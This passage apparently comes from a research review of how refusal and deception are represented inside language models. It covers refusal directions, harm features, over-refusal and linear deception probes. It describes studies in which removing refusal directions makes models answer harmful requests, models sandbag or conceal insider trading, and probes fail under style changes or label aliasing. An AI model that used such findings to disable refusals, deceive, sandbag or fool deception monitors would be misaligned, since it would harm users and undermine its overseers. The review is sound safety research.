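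The proportions depend on the search method. Chen and colleagues tested three methods on three tasks about names, dates and grammatical agreement. ACDC, which keeps every connection whose effect exceeds a threshold, found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. EdgePruning, which learns which connections to keep, found far more ADDER connections than either of the others. EAP, which estimates effects from gradients, found relatively few OR connections. But ADDER gates contributed the most to the model's output with all three methods.

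This matters for a logical account of the network because an ADDER gate isn't Boolean. A later threshold could turn its sum into a weighted vote, but that vote may have no short formula in AND and OR. The result isn't surprising, since a transformer's layers add their outputs to the residual stream.

The gate labels are inexact because activations are graded. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 0.5) outputs 0 with neither input, 0.5 with one and 1.5 with both. Removing one of two active inputs therefore changes its output by 1, while restoring one input when both are absent changes it by 0.5. The neuron counts as an AND gate if the experimenter ignores effects below 0.6, but as an ADDER if the cut-off is 0.4. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by making the two experiments find equal numbers of connections. Their method would also label an XOR gate as an ADDER, because its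 output, which is 1 with one input and 0 with neither or both, changes in both experiments. This mislabelling is probably uncommon. Removing both inputs of an XOR gate would return it to its original output, but in a follow-up test, removing two ADDER connections had a much larger effect than removing one.

On the task about names, AND gates usually combined components with different functions, while OR gates combined components with the same function. The gate labels therefore have some meaning, but the components are whole attention heads and MLP layers, each of which may carry many features.

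In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) use a stricter test, which checks whether a network follows a proposed algorithm step by step. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers. One hypothesis is that the model starts by adding the first two numbers and stores their sum in some part of its activations. If so, copying that part from a run on 1 + 2 + 9 into a run on 3 + 4 + 5 should change the answer from 12 to 8, because the stored sum would be 3 instead of 7.

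The test showed that the model held the three numbers separately up to layer 4 and had their total by layer 11. No single description of the steps was fully accurate in the layers between. Pîslar and colleagues therefore allow different algorithms for different inputs and can leave some inputs unexplained. On both this task and one about Boolean logic, they found that requiring a more accurate account meant explaining fewer inputs. A study of refusal could likewise report what share of requests a formula explains at a given level of accuracy.

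### Rules from inputs and outputs

The methods that work on the largest models don't look inside them at all. They mask parts of the input and measure how the output changes. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, define the effect of a set S of words as

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · u(T), with the sum running over every subset T of S,

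where |S| is the number of words in S, and u(T) is the model's output score when only the words in T are visible, minus its score when every word is masked.

Suppose u measures how strongly a model leans towards refusing. If u is 0.2 with only "make" visible, 1 with only "poison" and 4 with both, then the effect of the pair is 4 − 0.2 − 1 = 2.8. This is an AND effect, because it appears only when both words are present. The effects of each word and of the pair add up to the original score, since 0.2 + 1 + 2.8 = 4.

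The recovery is exact for every masked version of the input, but it would be for any function. Ten words form 1,023 non-empty sets, each with one score to explain. One can start with the single words and then give each larger set whatever effect makes up the remaining difference. Exactness is therefore no evidence of logic, as with the list of linear regions. Only sparsity, meaning that most of the effects are close to zero, can be evidence about the model. For parity, none of the effects is zero, and a set of k words has an effect of (−2)^(k−1), which is −512 for all ten words.

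Ren and colleagues prove that the effects are sparse under three conditions:

1. Sets of more than M words have no effect.
2. The model's average score never falls as more words become visible.
3. The average score doesn't drop too quickly when words are masked. If ū(m) is the average with m words visible, then ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m) for every smaller number m′.

If p = 1, for example, showing the model half as many words must preserve at least half of the average score. Under these conditions, the number of k-word sets with a noticeable effect grows no faster than n^(p+δ), where n is the number of words and δ is a correction that depends on the model's scores. The bound becomes much weaker if positive and negative effects nearly cancel.

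They tested three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion weights on 1,000 sentences, choosing ten words from each. The value of p was around 0.9 to 1.5, and between 84.5% and 89.9% of the sentences met the second condition. On average, 29 to 51 sets had an effect of at least 5% of the largest one, compared with a theoretical bound of 184 to 293. Even the sentences that did not meet the second condition had fairly sparse effects.

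This regularity is real, but it doesn't show that the models compute with logic, because two models that work in completely different ways could have the same list of effects. A model that only added up a score for each word would have at most ten effects, and none of them would involve an AND. The effects are numbers, so the full description is a weighted sum of ANDs, not a Boolean formula. Ren and colleagues attribute the sparsity to the task, not to the network's architecture or internal features.

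OR needs separate treatment, because an OR of ten words turns into all 1,023 AND effects. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, split the model's score into two parts, v = v_AND + v_OR, and describe the second part with effects that apply when at least one word of a set is visible:

I_OR(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) · v_OR(all words except those in L), with the sum running over every subset L of S.

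Any split gives an exact description. Li and Zhang choose the one with the smallest sum of absolute effects because it tends to give a short list. The balance between AND and OR therefore reflects this preference for short lists and may not match anything in the network.

### From toy tasks to safety

The closer a method is to the weights, the smaller the networks it has worked on.

| Method | Largest network described here | Length of the rules | Fidelity | Test |
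|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature channel coding | 64 hidden neurons | one AND per pair of inputs, in the decoded formulas | nearly every pair, with enough training data | comparison with the known formula |
| 2-SAT rules | two layers, 512 neurons in the MLP | 32 assignments spread over 34 neurons | 98.7–99.7% of answers unchanged | replacing neurons |
| Othello trees | 25 million weights | up to four conditions per AND | R² above 0.7 for 45% of layer 5 | replacing and deleting neurons |
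| NeuroLogic | 66 million weights | 114 ANDs of four to six conditions | same accuracy as the model | masking words |
| Attention rules | GPT-2 small, 124 million weights | about 100 pairs per feature | good for most features, worse in later layers | adding words |
| AND, OR and ADDER gates | GPT-2 small | 100 to 5,000 connections | similar to circuits found by removal alone | removing and restoring connections |
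| AND-OR interactions | 7 billion weights | about 30 to 50 sets per sentence | exact if one keeps every set | masking words |

These studies cover Boolean formulas, a board game, arithmetic, emotions in tweets and the prediction of ordinary text. They show what kinds of rules researchers can extract, but not what rules govern refusal, deception or sabotage, because none of the tasks involves those behaviours.

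Refusal would be the easiest behaviour to extract a rule for, because a researcher can generate many requests and see whether the model refuses. Masking every combination of ten phrases in a request takes only 1,024 runs, but the resulting rule would describe the request's wording rather than the model's features. A rule fitted to the last layers could match the model's behaviour almost perfectly just by using neurons that already encode the decision to refuse. A more informative rule would use features from earlier layers, such as "harmful" and "fictional", and would have to predict what happens when an experimenter switches each one on or off. Extracting rules for deception and sabotage would also require reliable examples of the behaviour, which are hard to collect from a model that deceives well.

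## Refusal: the most studied safety behaviour

A short rule for refusal might be "harmful AND NOT excused", where a fictional setting or a legitimate task such as translation could count as an excuse. In the best-known result about refusal, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 an even simpler mechanism, in which a single direction in the activations controls whether a chat model refuses. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a paper on safety across languages, suppressing this direction made models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

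This is good evidence that models have a linearly readable refusal signal and use it. It doesn't show whether the signal's exact strength matters, or how the model computes the signal, which could be the output of a long formula in earlier layers.

*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) measured how much of a refusal passes through this one signal. On 64 harmful prompts, the average log-odds of refusing were 4.9, a probability of about 99%. Disabling the connections that contribute most to the signal lowered the log-odds to −9.7, while disabling random connections barely changed them. Restoring only the activations' component along the refusal direction, which is one number per token, brought the log-odds back to 4.1, recovering 94% of the loss. The paper doesn't claim that all refusal is one-dimensional. The experiment restored the exact numbers, so it doesn't show whether a signal limited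 to two values would have been enough.

### Several directions with similar effects

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found whole cones of refusal directions. A cone contains every sum

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ,

where the directions b are perpendicular and the weights λ are zero or positive, with at least one above zero. They searched for cones in which every direction meets two conditions. Adding more of it makes refusal steadily more likely, and removing it stops the refusal of harmful requests while preserving the answers to harmless ones.

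A cone can exist even if the model computes a single weighted sum. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the activations along two perpendicular directions, and the model refuses when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5. If a harmful request gives x₁ = x₂ = 1, setting either number to 0 lowers the sum to 1 and stops the refusal. Adding 2 to either number makes the model refuse a harmless request for which both are 0. Both directions therefore control refusal, and so does any positive mixture of them.

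Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for directions where removing one leaves the others unaffected in later layers. They found several and concluded that refusal has more than one mechanism. The two conditions also resemble Chen and colleagues' removal and restoration tests, in which an input that passes both counts as part of a sum. This is only weak evidence that refusal is a sum, because a large enough addition to one input can switch on even an AND neuron.

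Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared the directions for 11 categories of refusal, ranging from hate speech to incomplete questions and tasks the model can't perform. Most pairs had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect. In Gemma 2 9B, on a test set where the model initially refused half of the requests, every direction raised the refusal rate above 90% for both harmful and harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. For example, one made the model stress that it wasn't human, and another made it say briefly that it was confused. Some of the similarity in their effects comes from the steering strengths, which were high enough to make the model refuse almost everything.

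Removing directions gave a different result. In Gemma, removing any single category's direction stopped at most 14% of refusals across the full range of prompts, but removing one direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 81%. A shared component explains this at least as well as an OR, in which any of several signals is enough for a refusal. If every pair of directions has a cosine similarity of 0.5, each direction can be written as a shared part plus an equally long part of its own. Removing one direction then leaves 71% of the shared part, while removing the average of all 11 leaves 29%. The 14% and 81% figures need some caution, because in another of Joad and colleagues' tests, removing the safety direction alone nearly eliminated safety refusals.

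Sparse autoencoder features similarly included a small core shared across categories and a long tail specific to one or a few, such as features for legal disclaimers. Joad and colleagues chose these features by how often they were active, not how strongly, and adding the average direction of the top ten was enough to produce refusals. Knowing whether a feature is on therefore helps to find the relevant ones, but this doesn't show that on/off values determine whether the model refuses.

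*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) divided the refusal direction in Gemma 2 9B into two groups of features, one linked to harmful content and one to questions about the model itself. Activating the first group on ordinary prompts made the model talk about content safety, and activating the second made it deflect by talking about itself. The two groups' effects were most distinct in layer 20. By layer 31, removing the harmful-content features also affected refusals of questions about the model, though the confidence interval for this effect nearly included zero. Two detectors that feed a partly shared later stage would produce this pattern.

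### From harm features to refusal features

*Minionese* also summarises a 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues, which found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Some prompts that stopped a model from refusing left its harmfulness signal intact, so the model had apparently still detected the harm.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similar separation in a multilingual model with 30 billion weights. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10. This change grew towards the later layers, while the harm signal peaked in layer 9. Even at that peak, the averages for harmful and harmless requests were only 0.95 standard deviations apart. If both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, the best threshold along the harm direction classifies about 68% of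 requests correctly. That is much too unreliable for an on/off input to a logic gate, although combining several directions could be more accurate.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harm features affect refusal features. For each of seven kinds of harm, the researchers found the features that mattered most for refusal. They classed the features that appeared in all seven lists as refusal features and the rest as harm features. They then set the harm features to negative values and measured the effect on the refusal features and on the probability of "I", the usual first word of a refusal.

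| Effect of the change | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in refusal features, harm features changed | 48% | 51% |
| Fall in refusal features, random features changed | 5% | 19% |
| Fall in probability of "I", harm features changed | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Fall in probability of "I", random features changed | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The random set was 100 times larger than the set of harm features, so the difference is good evidence that refusal depends on these particular features. But the features never take negative values in normal use, so the experiment may exaggerate the effect of harm being absent.

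*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar hierarchy in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in software, activate general "harmful request" features, which then promote refusal. The paper suggests that the model learned the separate dangers from ordinary text and that later safety training connected them. The hierarchy resembles an OR over kinds of harm, but the features involved in refusal form several loose groups, which Lindsey and colleagues interpret as a sign of something more complicated than one linear yes/no classifier.

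Many of the relevant features also have no obvious connection to harm. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) searched two models for features whose removal changed a refusal into an answer. Some of these features concerned harm or violence, but most had descriptions about programming or punctuation. The paper also assigned features to categories of harm according to which prompts activated them, but human annotators agreed with only 13% of the labels. A formula over these features might therefore predict refusals well but still not be readable.

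### A conjunction or a sum of evidence

Some refusals depend on a combination of facts in the request. Claude 3.5 Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but not with both, because mixing them produces a toxic gas. When a user asks how to make a bomb, features for "make" and "bomb" together activate features for making a bomb. Both cases show AND-like behaviour, but a sum with a threshold would behave the same way if its inputs were only on or off.

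The same is true of "harmful AND NOT excused". An experimenter has to vary how strong the features are to distinguish this logical rule from a model that subtracts the excuse from the harm and refuses if the result exceeds 0.5. The table compares the two.

| Harm | Excuse | Harmful AND NOT excused | Harm − excuse > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | answer | answer |
| 1 | 0 | refuse | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | answer | answer |
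| 3 | 1 | answer | refuse |

Enough harm overrides an excuse under the sum but not under the logical rule. No study appears to have tested this by setting both features to several strengths and recording whether the model refuses at each combination.

Prakash and colleagues come closest. They trained a factorisation machine, a classifier that scores a prompt as

w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ,

where each x is a feature's strength and the last sum covers every pair of features. If the features are 0 or 1, the product xᵢxⱼ is exactly AND. They used this classifier to choose features in Llama 3.1 8B, and removing those features stopped many more refusals than removing the ones with the largest weights in a linear probe. They concluded that the features interact nonlinearly.

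The comparison is indirect, for three reasons. The factorisation machine learned to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones rather than refusals from answers. Only its feature ranking used similarity to features that earlier experiments had linked to refusal. And pairwise products may not represent conjunctions, since the formula for OR also includes a product.

Prakash and colleagues also report stronger evidence of interaction. Many of the features they identified were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter (77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma). Removing only the active features stopped far fewer refusals than removing all of them. The inactive features are apparently backups that switch on when others are removed. A formula fitted to the model's normal activity would omit them, even though they preserve the refusal when another part fails.

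Yeo and colleagues tested something close to an excuse by adding words such as "fictional" to harmful requests. In one example from Gemma, this sharply reduced the refusal features' activity, and also suppressing the harm features had little further effect. AND NOT and a sum both predict this result. A sum predicts it because the refusal features' activity can't fall below zero, so if the excuse has already removed 90% of that activity, suppressing the harm features can remove at most the other 10%.

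Other results suggest that models weigh evidence. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes three borderline requests that Gemma 2 2B answered. It answered one, about a laboratory experiment with bacteria, even though an "infectious disease" feature pushed it towards refusing. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with access to a software tool still represented harmfulness but refused at a different threshold. Much of this change appeared as soon as the tool was available, before anyone asked the model to use it. If a tool raised the threshold, for example, a logical rule for refusal would need at least two levels of harm: "very harmful OR (moderately harmful AND NOT tool available)".

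Attention could compute something closer to a conjunction, because it multiplies features of one token by features of another. A report in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a model whose accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 100% to 48.1% when the questions included a harmful intention. Harm-detection features at one token and refusal features at another together reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. A product of two features is zero if either is absent, as with AND, but it grows with the strength of both.

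### Declining by default

The refusal circuit most like a logic gate handles questions the model can't answer, rather than harmful ones. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise. In any conversation between a user and the assistant, "can't answer" features are active by default. When the model recognises a name such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress them and the model answers. The condition for declining can be written as "the assistant is speaking AND NOT the answer is known". Outside a conversation, the same model continued a plain sentence about Batkin by guessing pickleball.

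Interventions mostly supported this account. Activating the known-answer features made the model name a seemingly random sport for Batkin. Suppressing them on the question about Jordan sometimes made it give replies such as "Underspecified". Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, which surprised Lindsey and colleagues. A strict AND NOT gate would behave this way, because a known answer would block the refusal whatever else was active. But the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

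The suppression is also graded. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named one that he didn't write. The known-entity features were active, but more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and suppressing them enough made the model decline. For a less famous researcher, activating the known-answer features more strongly had a larger effect. The model can therefore make mistakes when a name is familiar but the answer isn't, and treating "known" as an on/off feature would miss such cases.

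Other models may refuse for different reasons. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended. It never refused an obscure question about older facts, although it got about two thirds of those wrong. Its refusals seem to depend on signs that a question is recent rather than on whether the model can answer correctly.

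### Over-refusal depends on the task

Models also refuse harmless requests that look harmful, such as a request to translate an alarming sentence. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared these mistakes with correct refusals in Llama 3.1 8B. The average directions for the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.41. Removing the direction for harmful requests lowered the rate of correct refusals from 65% to 20%, and lowered the rate of mistaken refusals less, from 55% to 25%. With a method that applies a separate correction for each task, the model made no mistaken refusals and still refused 30% of harmful requests.

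Mistaken refusals were also spread over more dimensions, and they sat close to the correctly answered requests for the same task instead of forming a separate region. This makes a short rule less likely, because the formula grows with the number of tasks if every task needs its own clause. It doesn't rule out linear features, since a rule with several inputs would also need several directions, and some of the extra dimensions may reflect differences in subject matter.

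The evidence for separate task directions is limited because all 48 mistaken refusals in the main dataset came from translation and sentiment analysis. Maskey and colleagues also tested twelve tasks with 3,725 prompts and found that the model could refuse a text under one task and accept the same text under another. The decision depends on both the text and the task, but this result alone doesn't show whether the model combines them with a logical rule or by adding up evidence from each.

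### Reasoning models decide along the way

An ordinary chat model has to decide whether to refuse before it writes its first word. Reasoning models write a chain of thought first, and their decision can depend on what they write. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025), four reasoning models each wrote five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, then five answers from each chain. In all four models, answers from the same chain varied less than answers from different chains, which would not happen if the models had decided before writing the chain.

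The first sentence of the chain of thought sometimes determined whether the model complied. In an 8-billion-weight model trained to imitate the larger DeepSeek-R1, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 for the same request, where 1 means full compliance. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts for which the chain of thought mattered, so these results don't show how often this happens. On such prompts, a formula over the activations at the end of the request can't reliably predict the decision, because the outcome isn't settled until the model generates its chain of thought.

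Removing a single refusal direction also worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5–30%, so the direction seems to overlap with general abilities. Part of the difference could come from how Yamaguchi and colleagues estimated the direction, since one version averaged activations over the entire chain of thought.

### Repeated openings may make refusal look simple

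Refusals may lie close to one direction partly because training examples so often begin with the same words. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, shows how this could happen. When a model trains on a refusal whose first token is r, the gradient at the last layer is

g = Wp − w_r,

where p holds the model's predicted probabilities, the columns of W are the output vectors of all the tokens, and w_r is the output vector of r. Training moves the activations roughly opposite to g, and therefore towards w_r. If every refusal begins with "I'm sorry", each example pushes towards the same vector.

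Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, roughly the number of directions that carry a substantial part of the variation. For the first tokens of the training refusals, the stable rank equals 1 divided by the share of the most common token. It is 1 if all refusals begin the same way, 1.25 if 80% do, and 4 if four openings are equally common. In a 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, more varied openings tended to go with higher stable ranks in the gradients and activations, and with refusal that depended less on any single direction.

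Kazei's experiments suggest that refusal directions may partly control the opening words of a response. Three candidate directions in Qwen3-1.7B were 50 to 81 degrees apart, but adding any of them made most wrong answers begin like refusals. Only about a third continued as refusals, the same share as when Kazei supplied the opening words without changing the activations. Pushing the activations in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers but didn't affect questions the model had answered correctly, so the direction seems to control the opening rather than the knowledge behind it.

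The evidence on training comes from one small model, and repeated openings can't explain the separate harm features. But this evidence gives a specific reason not to assume that other safety behaviours have a geometry as simple as refusal's. A deceptive answer can begin the same way as an honest one, and sabotage may consist of a few altered lines in otherwise normal work, so neither has a standard opening for training to concentrate on.

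## Deception probes: tests on models that lie or sabotage

Lies have no standard opening words, so researchers look for signs of them in a model's activations. They usually train a linear probe to separate deceptive responses from honest ones. This tests whether deception is linearly readable, which is the first part of the logical picture. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1, and a probe that ranks almost every pair the wrong way round gives a score near 0.

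### High scores and false alarms

The best-known result is from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with two datasets, one with contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and one with responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic situations, where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The probes' AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999.

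The test situations differed from the training data, so this is good evidence that a linear probe can pick up something related to deception in a large model. But AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms a monitor would raise. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. If 100 out of a million responses were deceptive, the probe would catch at least 95 of them but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more deception.

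The false-alarm rate could also be higher in practice, because the 1% figure comes from chat unrelated to deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites follow-up work in which such probes often flagged harmless fiction and role-play. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the performance insufficient for a robust defence.

### Different kinds of deception

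Natarajan and colleagues tried the same approach on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, with ten test sets. Each training example was a factual statement that followed an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. They trained the probe to classify which instruction the model had received. The statement's truth couldn't identify the instruction, because the same statements appeared with both instructions and the probe's input excluded their last five tokens.

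With the original pair of instructions, the average AUROC was only 0.689. Natarajan and colleagues then wrote 57 other pairs, 23 of which described particular kinds of behaviour, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure. They chose the best single probe using a few examples from three of the test sets, and it averaged 0.721. Choosing the best of the 23 behaviour-specific probes for each test set raised the average to 0.797.

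| Test set | Original instructions | Best specific instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game (the model is told to lie) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |

(MASK is a benchmark that puts models under pressure to contradict their own beliefs.)

The last column somewhat overstates how well the probes work, because Natarajan and colleagues used the test results to pick each winner. With 23 probes to choose from, some would beat the original by luck. But the winning instructions often suited the kind of deception being tested. For example, instructions about lying under pressure worked best on MASK's known facts, and instructions about concealment did well on sandbagging. On synthetic data, probes chosen in advance for a known kind of deception also often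 beat the original.

The choice of instructions mattered much more than the other settings. Across 2,000 probes, it accounted for 70.6% of the variation in scores, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. Its share was almost the same in Llama-3.3-70B, at 71.0%. The layer's share may be low partly because the Gemma comparison covered only layers 20, 25 and 31.

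When Natarajan and colleagues trained a linear probe on 80% of a test set and tested it on the rest, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. A linear probe could therefore separate the examples in those sets almost perfectly, and the probes trained on instructions scored low because they had learned the wrong directions for the task. The high scores don't prove that deception itself is linearly readable, because the honest and deceptive examples in a set may also differ in their prompts or wording.

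### One direction, several, or something else

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) compared four explanations of what such probes detect. Deception could lie along a single direction, occupy a subspace of several dimensions, or form a cone. The probes could also be measuring entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, instead of deception.

The experiments used four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion weights. The main dataset contained factual questions with a system prompt asking for either honest or false answers. The other two were a role-playing dataset and MASK. On the factual questions, linear probes scored at least 0.998, which left almost no room for a nonlinear probe to improve, and one with a hidden layer of 256 neurons did no better.

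If deception had a single direction, a probe trained on one kind should also have worked on the others, but the probes did not reach the threshold of 0.90 that Kumar had set in advance. Using the layer that worked best for the new kind of deception did not fix the poor transfer in the two largest models. The entropy explanation also failed, because entropy's correlation with the probes' scores was at most 0.45 and removing its influence lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004. Transfer between kinds of deception would be uneven if deception were represented by a cone like those that Wollschläger and colleagues found for refusal, but Kumar's main conclusions concern the other three explanations.

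Kumar tested for a subspace by training probes on a few principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, and reports the scores.

| Components used | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |

Kumar rejects the single direction and concludes that the signal is spread over many weak features. But a linear probe on five components takes one weighted sum, so it still reads a single direction in the original activations. Suppose one component varies between −10 and 10 with the topic, and another is 1 for deceptive responses and −1 for honest ones. The first component alone is useless, but a probe on both can give it zero weight and read the second. The table therefore shows that deception is not the largest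 source of variation, but it doesn't show that reading deception takes several directions. The failure to transfer is better evidence against one direction for all deception.

Changes in style caused even larger failures. Kumar made the models answer in eight styles, including pirate speech, poetry and sarcasm. Probes trained on neutral text averaged 0.759 on the 4-billion-weight model and 0.485, slightly worse than guessing, on the 27-billion-weight model. After Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the probes scored 0.979 and 0.983 on the other four. The retrained probes were still linear, so narrow training data caused the earlier failure.

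Probes trained on contrasting instructions share a problem with labels, because the researchers label each training example by the instruction and not by whether the model lied. In Kumar's factual questions, 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive may not be lies, since the models sometimes answered correctly when told to lie. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a formula for how often the two labels agree. If both instructions are equally common, the rate is

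½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive],

where each d is how often the model lies under that instruction. A model that never lies when told to be honest, and lies 65% of the time when told to lie, gives 82.5% agreement. Jayabahu also tested whether such probes could separate actual lies from truthful answers when the model had been told to deceive. The AUROC was 0.607 for one held-out wording of the instruction and 0.080 for another. A probe can therefore be excellent at recognising an instruction to deceive and useless at recognising whether the model followed it.

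### Dropping the misleading components

A probe might fail on new data because it combines a general sign of deception with cues specific to its training set. Suppose component A is 1 for deceptive responses and −1 for honest ones in any setting. Component B has the same values in training but the opposite values in a new setting. A probe that computes A + 2B gives 3 for deceptive training examples and −3 for honest ones. In the new setting, these scores become −1 and 1, so the ranking reverses. Removing B restores the correct ranking without new training examples.

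In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on role-playing and tested them on sandbagging and two insider-trading tasks. They limited the probes to subsets of the first 100 principal components of the training data, choosing the subsets in different ways.

| Probe | Insider trading (report) | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
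| Trained on role-playing, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-playing, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-playing, components chosen using test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test task, all 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

In the third row, Yoo and Skapars added whichever component most improved the score on labelled examples from the new task. The probe's weights still came only from role-playing examples. About 15 components were enough for the insider-trading task and 14 for sandbagging. The other insider-trading task was less informative because the ordinary probe already scored 0.874.

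The useful components were hard to identify without the labels. Choosing the components with the largest weights in the role-playing probe did no better than using the full activations. Choosing by weight in a probe trained on sandbagging did worse than random on sandbagging. In the second row, a language model looked at examples that scored high or low on each component and judged whether the contrast would apply elsewhere. This recovered 78% of the possible improvement on insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging.

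The results suggest that probes trained on role-playing fail partly because they give weight to the wrong components. The results don't show that Llama uses the better components, because Yoo and Skapars did not intervene on them. All the probes were linear, so the results also can't show whether a nonlinear readout would transfer better.

### How a truth probe can score near zero

Jayabahu's main experiment shows an extreme version of the same problem. The model plays a game in which the system prompt gives it a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell the truth to an ally and lie to a rival.

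| User | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies. The secret bit and the expected answer are always the same there, so the labels don't determine which one the probe learns to detect. Jayabahu calls this ambiguity perfect aliasing. In conversations with rivals, the two are always opposite, so a probe that has learned to detect the expected answer will rank every pair there in the wrong order.

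Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards for playing the game well, until it lied to rivals every time. The letters that stood for 0 and 1 changed on every trial, so a probe couldn't succeed by reading which letter came next. At the final layer, a truth probe trained only on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 with rivals, while one trained on both scored 1.000 on the same held-out activations. The result held in three training runs, and other models trained to lie to rivals showed the same contrast.

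On rival trials, any probe's AUROC for the secret bit and its AUROC for the expected answer must add up to 1. The probe that scored 0.006 for the secret bit therefore scored 0.994 for the expected answer. Its low score does not by itself show that the model had stopped representing the truth or had learned to hide it.

The arithmetic is the same as in the XOR puzzle, where a probe could not separate a plain feature from an XOR that always matched it in training. Let t be the true bit and a the expected answer, both written as +1 or −1, and suppose that the activations encode t along one direction and k·a along a perpendicular one. A difference-of-means probe trained on allies then scores t(1 + k²) with allies and t(1 − k²) with rivals. If k = 2, the scores are 5t and −3t, so the probe is always right in training and always wrong in the test. When the training data contain both kinds of user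 equally often, a averages out and the probe's score depends only on t.

This would also explain why the reversal appeared only in later layers. In every model that showed the reversal and for which Jayabahu plots all layers, the probe trained on allies scored 1.000 at some earlier layers. If the signal for the answer grows through the layers, k rises above 1 in the later ones and the reading reverses.

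The probe trained on both groups wasn't the other probe with its sign reversed. Truth is the XOR of the expected answer and the user's role, so a weighted sum of those two features can't recover it. The activations must therefore contain further information that a linear probe can use.

However, the score isn't always near zero. Truth probes trained only on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 on two other models, which had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the secret bit and so were wrong about half the time. This suggests that the labels create the ambiguity but don't determine which direction a probe will find.

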